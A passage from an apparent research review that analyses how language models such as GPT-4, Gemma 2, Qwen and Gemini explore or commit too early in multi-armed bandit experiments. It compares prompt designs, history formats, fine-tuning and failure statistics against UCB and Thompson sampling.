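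The high φ may also come from a simple opening routine. Zhang and colleagues fitted the softmax rule to a program that plays each arm once and then always makes the greedy choice. The program does not use uncertainty, but the fit gave a φ of 3.25 and a ρ of 12.5. These values reproduce the routine. At first, the untried arm's extra uncertainty adds about 23 points, which outweighs ρ. After the program has tried both arms, uncertainty adds at most about 10 points to the less-known one, so ρ keeps the choice on the same arm.

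The values for o3-mini at high effort follow the same pattern. Its φ was 2.56 and its ρ was 4.6, compared with 1.1 for people. The untried arm starts with a bonus of about 18 points. Late in a ten-round game, an arm the model has tried only once has a bonus of about 5 points, which ρ almost cancels. Both measures fit a model that tests each arm early and then rarely explores again. Refitting φ without the rounds in which one arm was still untried would show whether o3-mini keeps seeking information after it has tried both.

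Such a routine may still explore enough, because one or two plays of each arm are often sufficient when the two arms' averages usually lie far apart. Ding and colleagues also found in simulations of 100 to 2,500 rounds that the best α was generally above 0.5, because a shorter game leaves less time to benefit from exploring. An α slightly above 0.5 could therefore be close to ideal in 300 rounds.

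The payout scale is another reason to doubt the low values. Ding and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a shock with a standard deviation of 1 is large, but the arms in Zhang and colleagues' game are often 10 points apart. Even at α = 0, an arm 10 points behind would almost never be chosen, so a few choices of such an arm could push the estimate down to zero. Zhang and colleagues do not mention rescaling the points. If they did not rescale them, the older models' apparent over-exploration may mean only that they sometimes chose an arm that was well behind.

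### Fitting human models to other agents

Before interpreting fitted values, researchers usually run a parameter recovery test. They simulate agents with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices and check whether they get the same parameters back. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with 100 simulated agents on the drifting bandit. The true average φ was 0.879 and the estimate was 0.872. The estimates of β and ρ were also close.

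This shows that the fitting procedure works for agents that follow the rule and have parameters in the human range. The test didn't cover values such as −8 or the ten-round game, where each run provides much less information about φ.

The fitted values are harder to interpret when an agent doesn't follow the rule. Zhang and colleagues fitted the rule to ε-greedy programs, which ignore uncertainty at every setting. As the share of random choices, ε, rose from 0 to 0.9, β fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01, correctly ranking the programs by how noisy they were. But φ was 3.3 when ε was 0, −4.5 when it was 0.1 and 27 when it was 0.9, falsely indicating directed exploration. When β is close to zero, even a tiny tendency in the choices translates into a huge number of points.

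Ding and colleagues ran a similar check on QCARE with three other kinds of simulated agent. The fitted α always ranked the agents correctly by how quickly their exploration faded. But none of the three had a bonus for uncertainty, so the check doesn't cover an agent that explores deliberately.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the choice rule may be wrong for language models, and they treat the parameters as a summary of behaviour, not as evidence that a model thinks like a person. The summary is incomplete even for people, since neural networks trained by Luo and colleagues could predict some of the behaviour that would count as noise under a simple rule.

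Sampling noise could also have produced the apparent effect of thinking. To check this, Zhang and colleagues repeated both bandit tasks in March 2026 at low, default and high sampling temperatures, and found no systematic change in the fitted parameters. They tested only the basic models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in place of the original DeepSeek-V3. The result makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for how those models explored, but it doesn't show how temperature affects a model that reasons at length before choosing.

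### Newer models choosing experiments

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a different effect of reasoning in newer models. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, they had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, choose laboratory experiments from large sets. They looked up each result in existing data and added it to the prompt. They then fitted a choice rule with one term for an experiment's predicted value and one for its uncertainty.

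The models chose experiments with lower uncertainty than those chosen by any of the standard search algorithms that used uncertainty, and reasoning strengthened this tendency. The models stated an intention to explore in 92 percent of their written reasoning, but the strength of that intention had little or no relation to how novel their choices were. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates helped only partly.

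The difference between the tasks may explain why reasoning had the opposite effect. In a two-armed bandit, a model's list of the results so far will show when one arm has hardly been tried. Among thousands of possible experiments, the uncertain ones are mostly those the prompt doesn't mention, but Akke and colleagues found that the models' proposals stayed close to experiments already in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' finding that thinking increases directed exploration may therefore apply only when the unfamiliar options are few and easy to see.

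## Detecting premature exploitation in long games

A choice model fitted to whole games describes how an agent chooses on average, so it can miss the games in which the agent gives up on the best arm early. Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for those games directly and found them with most of the prompts they gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, including some whose total reward looked good.

### Why short games and total reward can miss it

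In the main bandit task, the best of five buttons pays one coin on 60 percent of presses and the other four pay one on 40 percent. An agent that settles on a wrong button loses 0.2 coins a round on average. Over ten rounds it loses 2 coins, while luck typically moves the total by about 1.5. Over 500 rounds the loss is 100 coins, while luck typically moves the total by only about 11.

Even 100 rounds is short for detecting premature exploitation from rewards. Greedy choice earned about 48 coins in its median game and Thompson sampling about 49, although greedy choice abandoned the best button in nearly half of its games and Thompson sampling almost never did. Detecting this difference reliably from rewards alone would take roughly 200 games from each agent. The gap widens in longer games because an agent stuck on a wrong button keeps earning less than it could.

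Because every extra round costs another query, Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for warning signs that appear within 100 rounds and predict poor results later.

### Three measures of failure

They scored each set of games with three statistics:

- **SuffFailFreq** is the share of games with a suffix failure, in which the agent never chooses the best arm from a given round to the end. The main results use the halfway point.
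- **MinFrac** is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averaged over games. Multiplying it by the number of arms gives a scale on which 1 means that the agent chose all arms equally often.
- **GreedyFrac** is the share of rounds in which the agent chose an arm with the highest average reward so far.

Here is an invented game with three arms, of which A is the best:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
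|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | A | B | C | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy choice? | – | – | – | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The agent last plays A in round 4, so this game is a suffix failure. If five games out of ten end this way, SuffFailFreq is 0.5. C gets one of the ten plays, so MinFrac is 0.1, or 0.3 after multiplying by three. From round 4 on, when every arm has an average, the agent makes the greedy choice in six of the seven rounds, so GreedyFrac is 0.86.

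An agent that played A, B and C in strict rotation would have no suffix failure, but its scaled MinFrac would be 0.9. It would collect information and never use it, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a uniform-like failure. A high MinFrac is normal early in a game, when an agent has to try every arm, so the warning sign is a value that doesn't fall as the game goes on. A program that picked at random would score only about 0.75 after 100 rounds with five arms, because chance makes the counts uneven.

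These statistics can't separate directed from random exploration. An agent can avoid suffix failures by seeking out uncertain arms or simply by being noisy.

### The prompts and models

Five two-way choices gave 32 prompt designs:

- The story was about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements to users.
- The framing was neutral or hinted at exploration. In the button story, the hint called the model "a bandit algorithm".
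- The past results came as a raw history or a summarized history.
- The model had to name one arm or give a probability for each arm, from which the program then drew.
- The model had to answer at once or could use chain of thought.

The basic prompt uses the first option each time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the main button experiment, they tested GPT-4 on only ten representative combinations of prompt and temperature, with ten games each.

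### What GPT-4 did

The table shows most of the GPT-4 results after 100 rounds. The researchers rescaled the reward so that always pressing a wrong button scores 0 on average and always pressing the best one scores 1. The temperature is zero unless the table gives another value.

| Prompt or algorithm | Suffix failures | Scaled MinFrac | GreedyFrac | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
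| Basic, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Basic with chain of thought | 50% | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Basic with hint | 70% | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Basic, asking for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Hint, summary and chain of thought | 30% | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| The same, asking for probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Hint, summary and chain of thought with a reminder | 0% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
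| Greedy choice | 48% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 either found the best button quickly and stayed with it or hardly ever pressed it, depending on the game. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the test of this prompt to 20 games of 500 rounds each, more than 60 percent of the games ended in suffix failure, and GPT-4's reward was well below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

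The hint alone did not help, although with ten games the rise from 50 to 70 percent may be chance. A more direct instruction may work better. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested models with and without an explicit instruction to explore, and reports that models left to infer the need to explore often committed early to a worse arm.

Asking for probabilities prevented suffix failures but caused uniform-like ones. A model that gives the best button a 40 percent chance and each of the others 15 percent will never abandon the best button, but it loses 0.12 coins per round on average, however long the game lasts. In a follow-up of 20 games with 200 rounds, GPT-4's MinFrac did not fall over time as it did for the algorithms, and its reward was clearly lower. Asking for probabilities does not always have this effect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a later experiment by Park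 and colleagues that also asked for them. Both GPT-4 and GPT-4o succeeded on the same bandit, but only when the prompt gave extra weight to the results of rarely chosen arms.

Only one combination avoided both failures. It included the hint, summarized history, chain of thought and a reminder at the end of the prompt to think step by step. In 40 more games of 200 rounds, it had a single suffix failure, and its scaled MinFrac fell to 0.29.

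The same combination did not work for the other models. With the hint, summarized history and chain of thought at temperature zero, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85 percent of 20 games and Llama 2 in all ten. These models reasoned in writing without a reminder. GPT-3.5 made the greedy choice every time but failed far more often than the greedy algorithm, probably because it did not begin by trying every button, as the algorithm does. Its MinFrac was about zero, so it left at least one button untried in nearly every game. An agent that settles on one button without comparing it to the rest will miss the best of five in 80 percent of games.

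Testing only on the easier four-armed bandit, where greedy choice also does well, would have missed the problem. GPT-4 had no suffix failures there with any of the button prompts, including the basic one, although the researchers played only three games per prompt.

### Why the successful prompt earned less

After 100 rounds, the successful prompt's median reward was 0.47, compared with 0.63 for the basic prompt. One reason is that exploration lowers reward early in a game. With the successful prompt, GPT-4 pressed even its least-used button about seven times per game. With the basic prompt, it pressed that button less than once per game, so it gave up little reward in the games where it happened to settle on the right button.

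The median also hides failures. If an agent fails in slightly less than half of its games, as greedy choice does, the median game is a success. At 200 rounds, greedy choice had suffix failures in 47 percent of games, but its median reward was 0.60, against 0.59 for Thompson sampling. In ten games, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth results. If five games fail and five succeed, it is typical of neither group, and one more success or failure can shift it a long way.

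Luck also moves the rescaled reward of a single 100-round game by about 0.25 in either direction, so the median of ten games is uncertain by about 0.1 even if the agent plays the same way every time. The 0.16 difference between 0.63 and 0.47 is not much larger.

### How much ten games can show

Ten games are enough to detect a failure rate far above UCB's. If GPT-4 with the basic prompt had failed as rarely as UCB, the chance of five or more suffix failures in ten games would have been less than one in a million. But GPT-4's true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, so ten games are too few to tell whether it did better or worse than greedy choice.

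Ten games are too few to establish success. An agent that fails 26 percent of games has about a 5 percent chance of getting through ten without a failure, (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, so a failure rate of up to about 26 percent is still possible after ten games without one (at one-sided 95 percent confidence). The reminder to think step by step seems to have reduced suffix failures from three in ten to none, but a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time if the reminder had no effect.

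The 40 additional games are better evidence, especially because Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran them after choosing the successful prompt. With one failure in 40 games, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11 percent. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 games without a failure, or 11,800 queries at 200 rounds per game.

An agent that plays only 100 rounds may be right to stop testing an arm that has done badly, so even a good strategy will have some suffix failures. Researchers therefore need to run UCB and Thompson sampling on the same bandit and compare their suffix failure rates with the agent's, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues did.

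### Too greedy or too uniform?

The GPT-4 table shows that with the basic prompt, the model failed about as often as greedy choice but chose the button with the highest average so far in only 52 percent of rounds. It settled early, and the records of individual games show it staying on one button for several rounds in a row, which could be perseveration.

Some of these choices may have come from misreading the results. Harris and Slivkins (2025) found in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when given a raw history, often failed to identify the arm with the highest average, particularly if the history was long.

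To find out whether models were too greedy or too uniform, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested single rounds, which need far fewer queries than full games. They showed GPT-3.5 the first 30 rounds of a game and asked for the next choice, using 50 histories each from random choice, UCB and Thompson sampling. They counted how often the model chose the arm with the best average reward and how often it chose the least-tried arm.

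The answers depended heavily on the histories. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46 percent of cases after random play, but in only 9 percent after its own play, because it had already explored the arms worth exploring. So there is no single correct rate to compare a model with.

Two of the four prompts gave fairly clear results. GPT-3.5 looked too greedy when summarized history was added to the basic prompt, and too uniform when the hint was added. Krishnamurthy and colleagues judged the rates for the basic prompt and the chain-of-thought version to be within a reasonable range, even though both prompts failed in whole games. That judgement is generous to the basic prompt, which led to fewer greedy choices than either algorithm made, on all three kinds of history.

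A single round also can't show whether a model keeps leaving out the same arm. Two agents could have the same greedy rate, each departing from the greedy choice in 30 percent of rounds. One might spread these choices over all the other arms, while the other alternates between the same two arms and never tries the remaining three. If the best arm is among those three, the second agent will miss it.

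### Untried arms and repeated choices in Gemma 2

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured such neglect directly. They tested Gemma 2, an open model from Google, at three sizes: 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Their main measure was action coverage, the share of arms that the model has tried at least once. Low coverage makes a suffix failure unavoidable in any game where the best arm is among those the model never tries.

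In games with ten coloured buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried an average of 40 percent of the buttons when using chain of thought, and the two larger models tried 65 percent. Without chain of thought, all three tried about 25 percent. The models stopped trying new buttons after roughly ten rounds, with about 40 rounds left. If the best button was as likely to be tried as any other, the larger models using chain of thought never pressed it in about 35 percent of games.

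The labels mattered here too. When the arms had numbers as names, the largest model's coverage rose to almost 90 percent.

Low coverage is not always a mistake. With 20 arms, the larger models tried only 45 percent of them, yet after 50 rounds they had less regret than UCB, which had to spend 20 rounds trying every arm once. Schmied and colleagues acknowledge that 50 rounds are too few for 20 arms.

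#### Frequency bias

In an ordinary game, the arm an agent has played most usually also has the best average, so it is hard to tell a habit from a greedy choice. Schmied and colleagues separated the two by constructing game histories. They let a random player make 2 to 10 choices, repeated the last choice up to 100 more times in the record, and read the model's probability for each of the ten arms. They classed a choice of the repeated arm as greedy if that arm also had the best average, and as "frequent" only if another arm had a better one.

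The smallest model chose the most frequent arm 96 percent of the time, and it became more certain the more often that arm appeared. The largest model chose that arm 14 percent of the time and mostly chose greedily instead. Larger size removed most of this bias but did not produce exploration. The most frequent arm in these histories was also the most recent, so the test doesn't show which of the two the small model was copying.

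#### Correct reasoning followed by a greedy choice

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and choose accordingly. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the one UCB would have picked. It was correct in 87 percent of cases. After correct reasoning, however, the model chose that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases it took the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper gives slightly different figures, 89 and 64 percent, in other places.)

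Every one of these greedy errors happened while at least one button was still untried. Once the agent has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best button overall, so Schmied and colleagues would count choosing it as correct. UCB gives untried buttons an infinite score. In one example, the model also gave them an infinite score, but it wrote that it would explore them later and pressed green because green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

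Spotting an untried button is also the easiest part of the UCB calculation, so the 87 percent may overstate how well the model could apply UCB later in a game. But the example shows why researchers should score choices rather than stated intentions, and Akke and colleagues' laboratory experiments suggest the same.

### Can reinforcement learning fix it?

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results and adjusts its weights to make the choices that led to them more likely. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models this way on 50-round bandits, using the payouts as the reward and penalizing invalid answers. The models wrote a chain of thought before each choice, and the training reinforced both the reasoning and the choice.

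Training lowered regret for both model sizes. For the smallest model with ten buttons, coverage first fell, then rose to about 12 percentage points above its starting level. The model's frequency bias also weakened: the share of frequent choices fell from 70 to 35 percent when the record contained at most ten repetitions, though it stayed high after many repetitions. Without chain of thought, the trained model barely matched the untrained model with chain of thought.

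Simple additions had larger effects:

- When a program made the models try every arm at the start, regret fell more than with any other method they compared, and the largest model came close to UCB even without training. It could use the information once it had it.
- When the training reward included an extra point for each untried arm, coverage rose from 50 to 70 percent.
- When the smallest model trained on a large set of games played by UCB, its regret was similar to UCB's.

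The extra point trains a model to try every arm once. It is a strong incentive because the arms' average payouts lay between 0 and 1. All the games had 50 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trained model would explore less when fewer rounds remained, as directed exploration requires.

#### Lower regret with more suffix failures

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a drawback. They used four methods to train Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 50-round games, then had it play 64 games of 300 rounds. In one method, the model copied worked UCB calculations. The other three used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for its payouts, for choosing arms with a high true average, or for making the same choice as UCB.

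The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version on five arms with normally distributed rewards. A suffix failure here means that the agent never chooses the best arm from round 150 on.

| Agent | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Greedy choices | Games with suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Copying UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
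| Rewarded for payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 of 64 |
| Rewarded for true averages | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy choice | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

All four methods raised the reward and introduced suffix failures that the untrained model did not have. The trained models' failure rates are close to UCB's, and with 64 games the difference between three and six failures could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues' claim that training made the model greedier is better supported than their claim that it made the model fail more often than a good algorithm.

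The written reasoning shows how the model rewarded for matching UCB became greedy. In the version of UCB that Chen and colleagues used, an arm's bonus is 0.5 × √(log t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has played the arm. The bonus of an arm played once grows from 0.99 at round 50 to 1.19 at round 300, so UCB eventually tries a neglected arm again. In its reasoning, the model replaced log t with log(n + 1). With that formula, the bonus of an arm played once stays at 0.42 for the whole game, so one bad early result can stop the model from ever playing the arm again.

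A bonus that stays fixed is not always a problem, and its size relative to the payouts also matters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a UCB baseline whose bonus also stays fixed, and it failed in only 2 percent of games. Its bonus was 1 for an arm played once, and the payouts were 0 or 1.

Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased exploration, while Chen and colleagues found that it increased exploitation. The models' behavior before training may explain the difference. The small Gemma model stopped trying new arms after about ten rounds, so it could get more reward by exploring. Qwen, which was given a summarized history, made the greedy choice in only 49 percent of its first 50 rounds, so it could get more reward by exploiting. In both studies, training pushed the model towards behavior that increased reward within 50 rounds. A strategy that does well over that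 period can still abandon the best arm in a longer game, and a researcher who reports only average regret would miss this.

### Tests of newer models

Early commitment still appeared in tests published in 2026, though few repeated the original experiment. Gurjar and colleagues used the same bandit set-up but tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so their results show little about larger or newer models.

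Austin and colleagues adapted the successful prompt from the 2024 study for their ten-round bandit. When the arms had random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B came close to UCB's regret, while OLMo-3.1-32B did worse. Each arm's payout was fixed in these games, so early luck couldn't mislead a model. The Gemini and Qwen results therefore do not show that these models would avoid suffix failures on a noisy bandit.

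GPT-5 did less well in a noisier task. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), GPT-5 and two other models repeatedly chose which of several peer agents to rely on. All three often committed to one peer after a few early results and kept choosing it. GPT-5 explored more than the other two but remained far from UCB.

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found that models committed early in three non-bandit search tasks. Each task gives a model a limited number of queries to find the best solution and contains traps that look promising at first. In one task, a tree, the trap branches give good rewards early and then hardly improve, while the good branches start low and keep rising. With 36 queries, GPT-5 outside its reasoning mode scored 62 percent as high as a simple search program on the tree, and about 90 percent as high on the other two tasks.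 Reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. GPT-5-mini's score on the tree fell from 71 to 56 percent of the program's when it reasoned at medium effort.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same total number of queries among several independent attempts and kept the best result. They proved that an ideal searcher gains nothing from this on their tasks, but the models' scores improved. A new attempt isn't committed to the first promising solution from an earlier one, so the improvement is consistent with the idea that early commitment had lowered the models' scores. Researchers could apply the same check to other search tasks without knowing the best solution.

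Other results suggest that newer models have overcome at least part of the problem. Harris and Slivkins found that GPT-5-mini always identified the arm with the highest average from a raw history, which GPT-4 often could not do. In Zhang and colleagues' 300-round games, models with advanced reasoning came close to UCB's regret, although the QCARE estimate for o3-mini suggested that its exploration faded too quickly. Those games had only two arms, and a model can have low average regret despite occasional suffix failures. Researchers do not seem to have published suffix failure rates on the original five-armed bandit for the strongest models of 2026.

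## Raw and summarized history

Only one GPT-4 prompt avoided both kinds of failure in the five-button game, and it summarized the model's past results. If the summary was the reason, GPT-4's main difficulty may have been reading the record rather than deciding when to explore. Researchers can test this by changing only how the prompt presents the record.

### The same ten rounds in both forms

The table shows ten invented rounds in the wording that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used.

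| Raw history | Summarized history |
|---|---|
| blue button, reward 1 | blue button: pressed 6 times with average reward 0.67 |
| green button, reward 0 | green button: pressed 1 times with average reward 0.00 |
| blue button, reward 0 | red button: pressed 2 times with average reward 0.50 |
| red button, reward 1 | yellow button: pressed 1 times with average reward 0.00 |
| blue button, reward 1 | purple button: pressed 0 times |
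| blue button, reward 0 | |
| yellow button, reward 0 | |
| blue button, reward 1 | |
| red button, reward 0 | |
| blue button, reward 1 | |

To get blue's average from the raw history, a model has to find the six blue lines, add up their rewards to get 4, and divide by 6. It has to do the same for every other button. After 200 rounds the raw history is 200 lines long, while the summary still has five lines, and a program has already done the arithmetic.

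The summary also puts the number of observations next to each average, which makes it easy to see that red's 0.50 comes from only two presses. Purple isn't in the raw list, so a model can notice it only by checking the list against the instructions, but the summary has a line for it. UCB would press purple next because it is untried. Among the other four buttons, red has the highest UCB score, at 1.21 compared with 1.07 for blue. A model that looks only at the averages would press blue.

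The summary leaves out the order of the results. This loses no information when the payout rates are fixed, because a reward from round 1 is as informative as one from round 10. In a drifting bandit, the same summary would mix old results with recent ones and hide the drift.

### The direct comparison

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the successful GPT-4 prompt for 200 rounds. They then replaced the summary with a raw history but kept the hint to explore and the written reasoning. Each version played 40 games.

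| Agent | Suffix failures | Scaled MinFrac | Greedy choices | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw history | 12% | 0.11 | 75% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4, summarized history | 3% | 0.29 | 68% | 0.54 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.12 | 81% | 0.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 0.23 | 66% | 0.59 |

The failure rates correspond to about five out of 40 games for one prompt and one out of 40 for the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.20. If the form of the history had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about one experiment in five. The researchers would have needed roughly 125 games per prompt, or 50,000 queries, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size. They sent about that many queries to GPT-4 in the whole study.

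They judged the raw version a failure and the summarized version a success. Both verdicts are reasonable when compared with UCB. An agent with UCB's failure rate would fail five or more times in 40 games in only about one of 800 experiments, while one failure is about what we would expect. But this doesn't establish that the two versions differ.

With the raw history, GPT-4 stayed on one button for long stretches of individual games, though less than with the basic prompt. With the summary, it switched much more often. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also plotted, for each game, the share of rounds so far in which GPT-4 had chosen the best button. The raw-history games looked like UCB's, apart from several in which the share fell towards zero. In almost all the summarized games, the share rose slowly towards one, as it does for Thompson sampling.

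MinFrac supports the visual impression from the plots. GPT-4 pressed its least-used button about 12 times per game with the summary and about four times with the raw history, so the summary seems to have made it spread its choices more widely. It is less certain that the summary also prevented failures, and the extra exploration lowered the median reward over 200 rounds.

### A summary without reasoning or a hint

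When Krishnamurthy and colleagues added only the summary to the basic prompt, GPT-4 made the greedy choice in 99 percent of rounds, up from 52 percent. It had suffix failures in six of ten games, compared with five for the basic prompt. A summary makes the option with the highest average easy to find, so a model with no reason to explore can keep choosing that option.

This is clearer with GPT-3.5. The researchers tested four pairs of prompts at temperature zero, with the model naming a single button. The prompts in each pair differed only in the form of the history, and each prompt was tested in 20 games.

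| Rest of the prompt | Suffix failures, raw | Suffix failures, summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 85% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 85% |
| Hint | 30% | 85% |
| Hint and chain of thought | 65% | 85% |

In every pair, the summarized prompt had more failures. GPT-3.5 made the greedy choice in at least 95 percent of rounds with each of the summarized prompts, so it evidently used the averages but ignored the buttons marked as untried.

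GPT-4 therefore succeeded with a combination of a summary, a hint and reasoning. The researchers did not test the summary with only the hint or only the reasoning, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 needed both. The summary also changes several things at once, which a test could separate by giving the model only the counts or only the averages. If the counts were enough, the model's problem would have been overlooking how little data it had on some arms, not failing at arithmetic.

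The arithmetic may matter less for newer models, since GPT-5-mini could already find the highest average in a raw list, but they could still overlook an arm that never appears in the list.

### Supplying the exploration bonus

In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) also gave models UCB's exploration bonus. A program calculated each arm's average reward and bonus and put both numbers in the prompt. The researchers compared this with raw and summarized histories on 16 ordinary bandits with 5 or 20 arms, which were described as videos or items of clothing.

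Two other tasks were contextual bandits, in which the best arm depends on information the agent sees before each choice. The model had to recommend one of 10 or 30 films to a new user each round, given details such as the user's age and occupation. The program estimated each film's reward by linear regression and calculated the bonus from the uncertainty of that estimate. Neither task had a version with summarized history.

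Every agent played each bandit 30 times. Each agent's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons with other agents in which it earned significantly more reward. A statistical tie does not count as a win, so two equally good agents can both score low.

| Information in the prompt | Gemma-2B | Gemma-9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Flash, contextual | Pro, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
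| Raw history | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Summarized history | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Averages and bonuses | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |

UCB won 90.6 percent of its comparisons on the ordinary bandits, and its contextual version won 96.4 percent on the others.

The summary helped the two Gemini models but not Gemma-9B. The printed prompts for the ordinary bandits all include a hint to explore, and none asks for reasoning. Pro's gain therefore suggests that a summary can help some models without chain of thought. Adding the bonus to the summary made no clear difference.

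Nie and colleagues suggest that the bonus is crucial when there are many arms or the task is complex. Flash's results on the ordinary bandits fit this. Compared with raw history, the bonus lowered Flash's win rate with 5 arms and raised it with 20. Pro, however, gained more with 5 arms than with 20.

The large gains on the contextual bandits are also hard to attribute to the bonus, because the program supplied the reward estimates at the same time. These estimates came from a regression, so the model did not have to do the difficult work of predicting which film a new user will like from a list of past users. Testing the estimates without the bonuses would show how much the bonuses added. The contextual scores are also coarse, since each comes from only 28 comparisons.

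### Is a model that receives the bonus exploring?

Nie and colleagues point out that a model given these numbers only has to add two values for each arm and choose the arm with the largest sum. If it does this, its choices match UCB's and count as directed exploration by the usual measures. But the program sets how much each arm's uncertainty counts, and the model only applies the rule. The result would show that the model can use a measure of uncertainty, but not that it can recognise uncertainty in a record of results.

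The models did not follow the rule either. The table gives averages over the bandits that paid 1 or 0. MinFrac is in percent, on the same scale as before.

| Agent | MinFrac after 100 rounds | MinFrac after 1,000 rounds | Rounds on the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 82.3% | 15.3% | 65.0% |
| Flash, summary | 10.2% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| Flash, averages and bonuses | 11.3% | 1.1% | 16.8% |
| Pro, summary | 79.0% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
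| Pro, averages and bonuses | 73.8% | 9.5% | 23.9% |

Flash's MinFrac fell to about a tenth of its earlier value while the number of rounds grew tenfold, so its least-used arm got almost no plays after round 100. UCB nearly doubled the plays of its least-used arm over the same period, because in this version the bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing. Flash did not respond to the growing bonus in its prompt. With the summary alone, it found the best arm less often than random choice would, which would find it 12.5 percent of the time if the 5-arm and 20-arm bandits count equally.

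Pro tried all the arms early on, much as UCB did, and then narrowed its choices, but it often settled on the wrong arm. With the summary, it chose the best arm in about 25 percent of the last 250 rounds, compared with 72 percent for UCB. Nie and colleagues fitted a curve to regret and concluded that, with a summary or bonuses, Pro's regret grew almost as slowly as a good algorithm's. These choice rates make that conclusion look optimistic, at least for the harder bandits.

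*When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes a method in which the language model predicts each arm's reward several times. A program adds the standard deviation of each arm's predictions to their average as an exploration bonus, then picks the arm with the highest total. The program handles exploration, but it relies on the model's predictions to measure uncertainty. This measure is imperfect because predictions at a temperature above zero also vary through sampling noise, and an arm would get almost no bonus if the model kept making nearly the same wrong prediction about it.

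### Demonstrations and fine-tuning

Nie and colleagues also tried to teach the models UCB's behaviour. They either put five games played by UCB into the prompt as examples or fine-tuned Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the history. The table shows the win rates on the ordinary bandits.

| Method | Raw history | Summarized history |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, no teaching | 27.7% | 34.8% |
| Flash, examples in the prompt | 27.5% | 50.2% |
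| Flash, fine-tuned | 65.6% | 28.3% |
| Pro, no teaching | 45.5% | 60.0% |
| Pro, examples in the prompt | 39.1% | 56.4% |

(In some places the paper describes the summarized histories in the taught versions as also containing the bonuses.)

Examples helped Flash only when summarized and did not help Pro. Fine-tuning gave the best result, but only with raw histories. Nie and colleagues suggest that the full sequence holds richer information. That can't be the whole explanation, because UCB's choices on these bandits depend only on the counts, averages and round number, all of which the summary contains.

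On the contextual bandits, the fine-tuned Flash had learned to use the estimates and bonuses well but still depended on them. It reached 89.3 percent with them, close to the algorithm it had copied, and 28.6 percent with raw histories.

The models' learning carried over to harder problems to some extent. After fine-tuning on easy bandits with 5 arms, Flash won 48.4 percent of comparisons on hard bandits with 20 arms, compared with 34 percent for the original model given a summary.

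### When there is too little to average

A summary works in the five-button game because each button has many results. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that this stops being true when there are many arms or contexts. Suppose an agent chooses which of 10 films to recommend to each of 100 kinds of user. There are 1,000 combinations of film and user type, so after 200 rounds at least 800 have no result and most of the rest have only one. A table of averages would then be little more than the raw list reordered.

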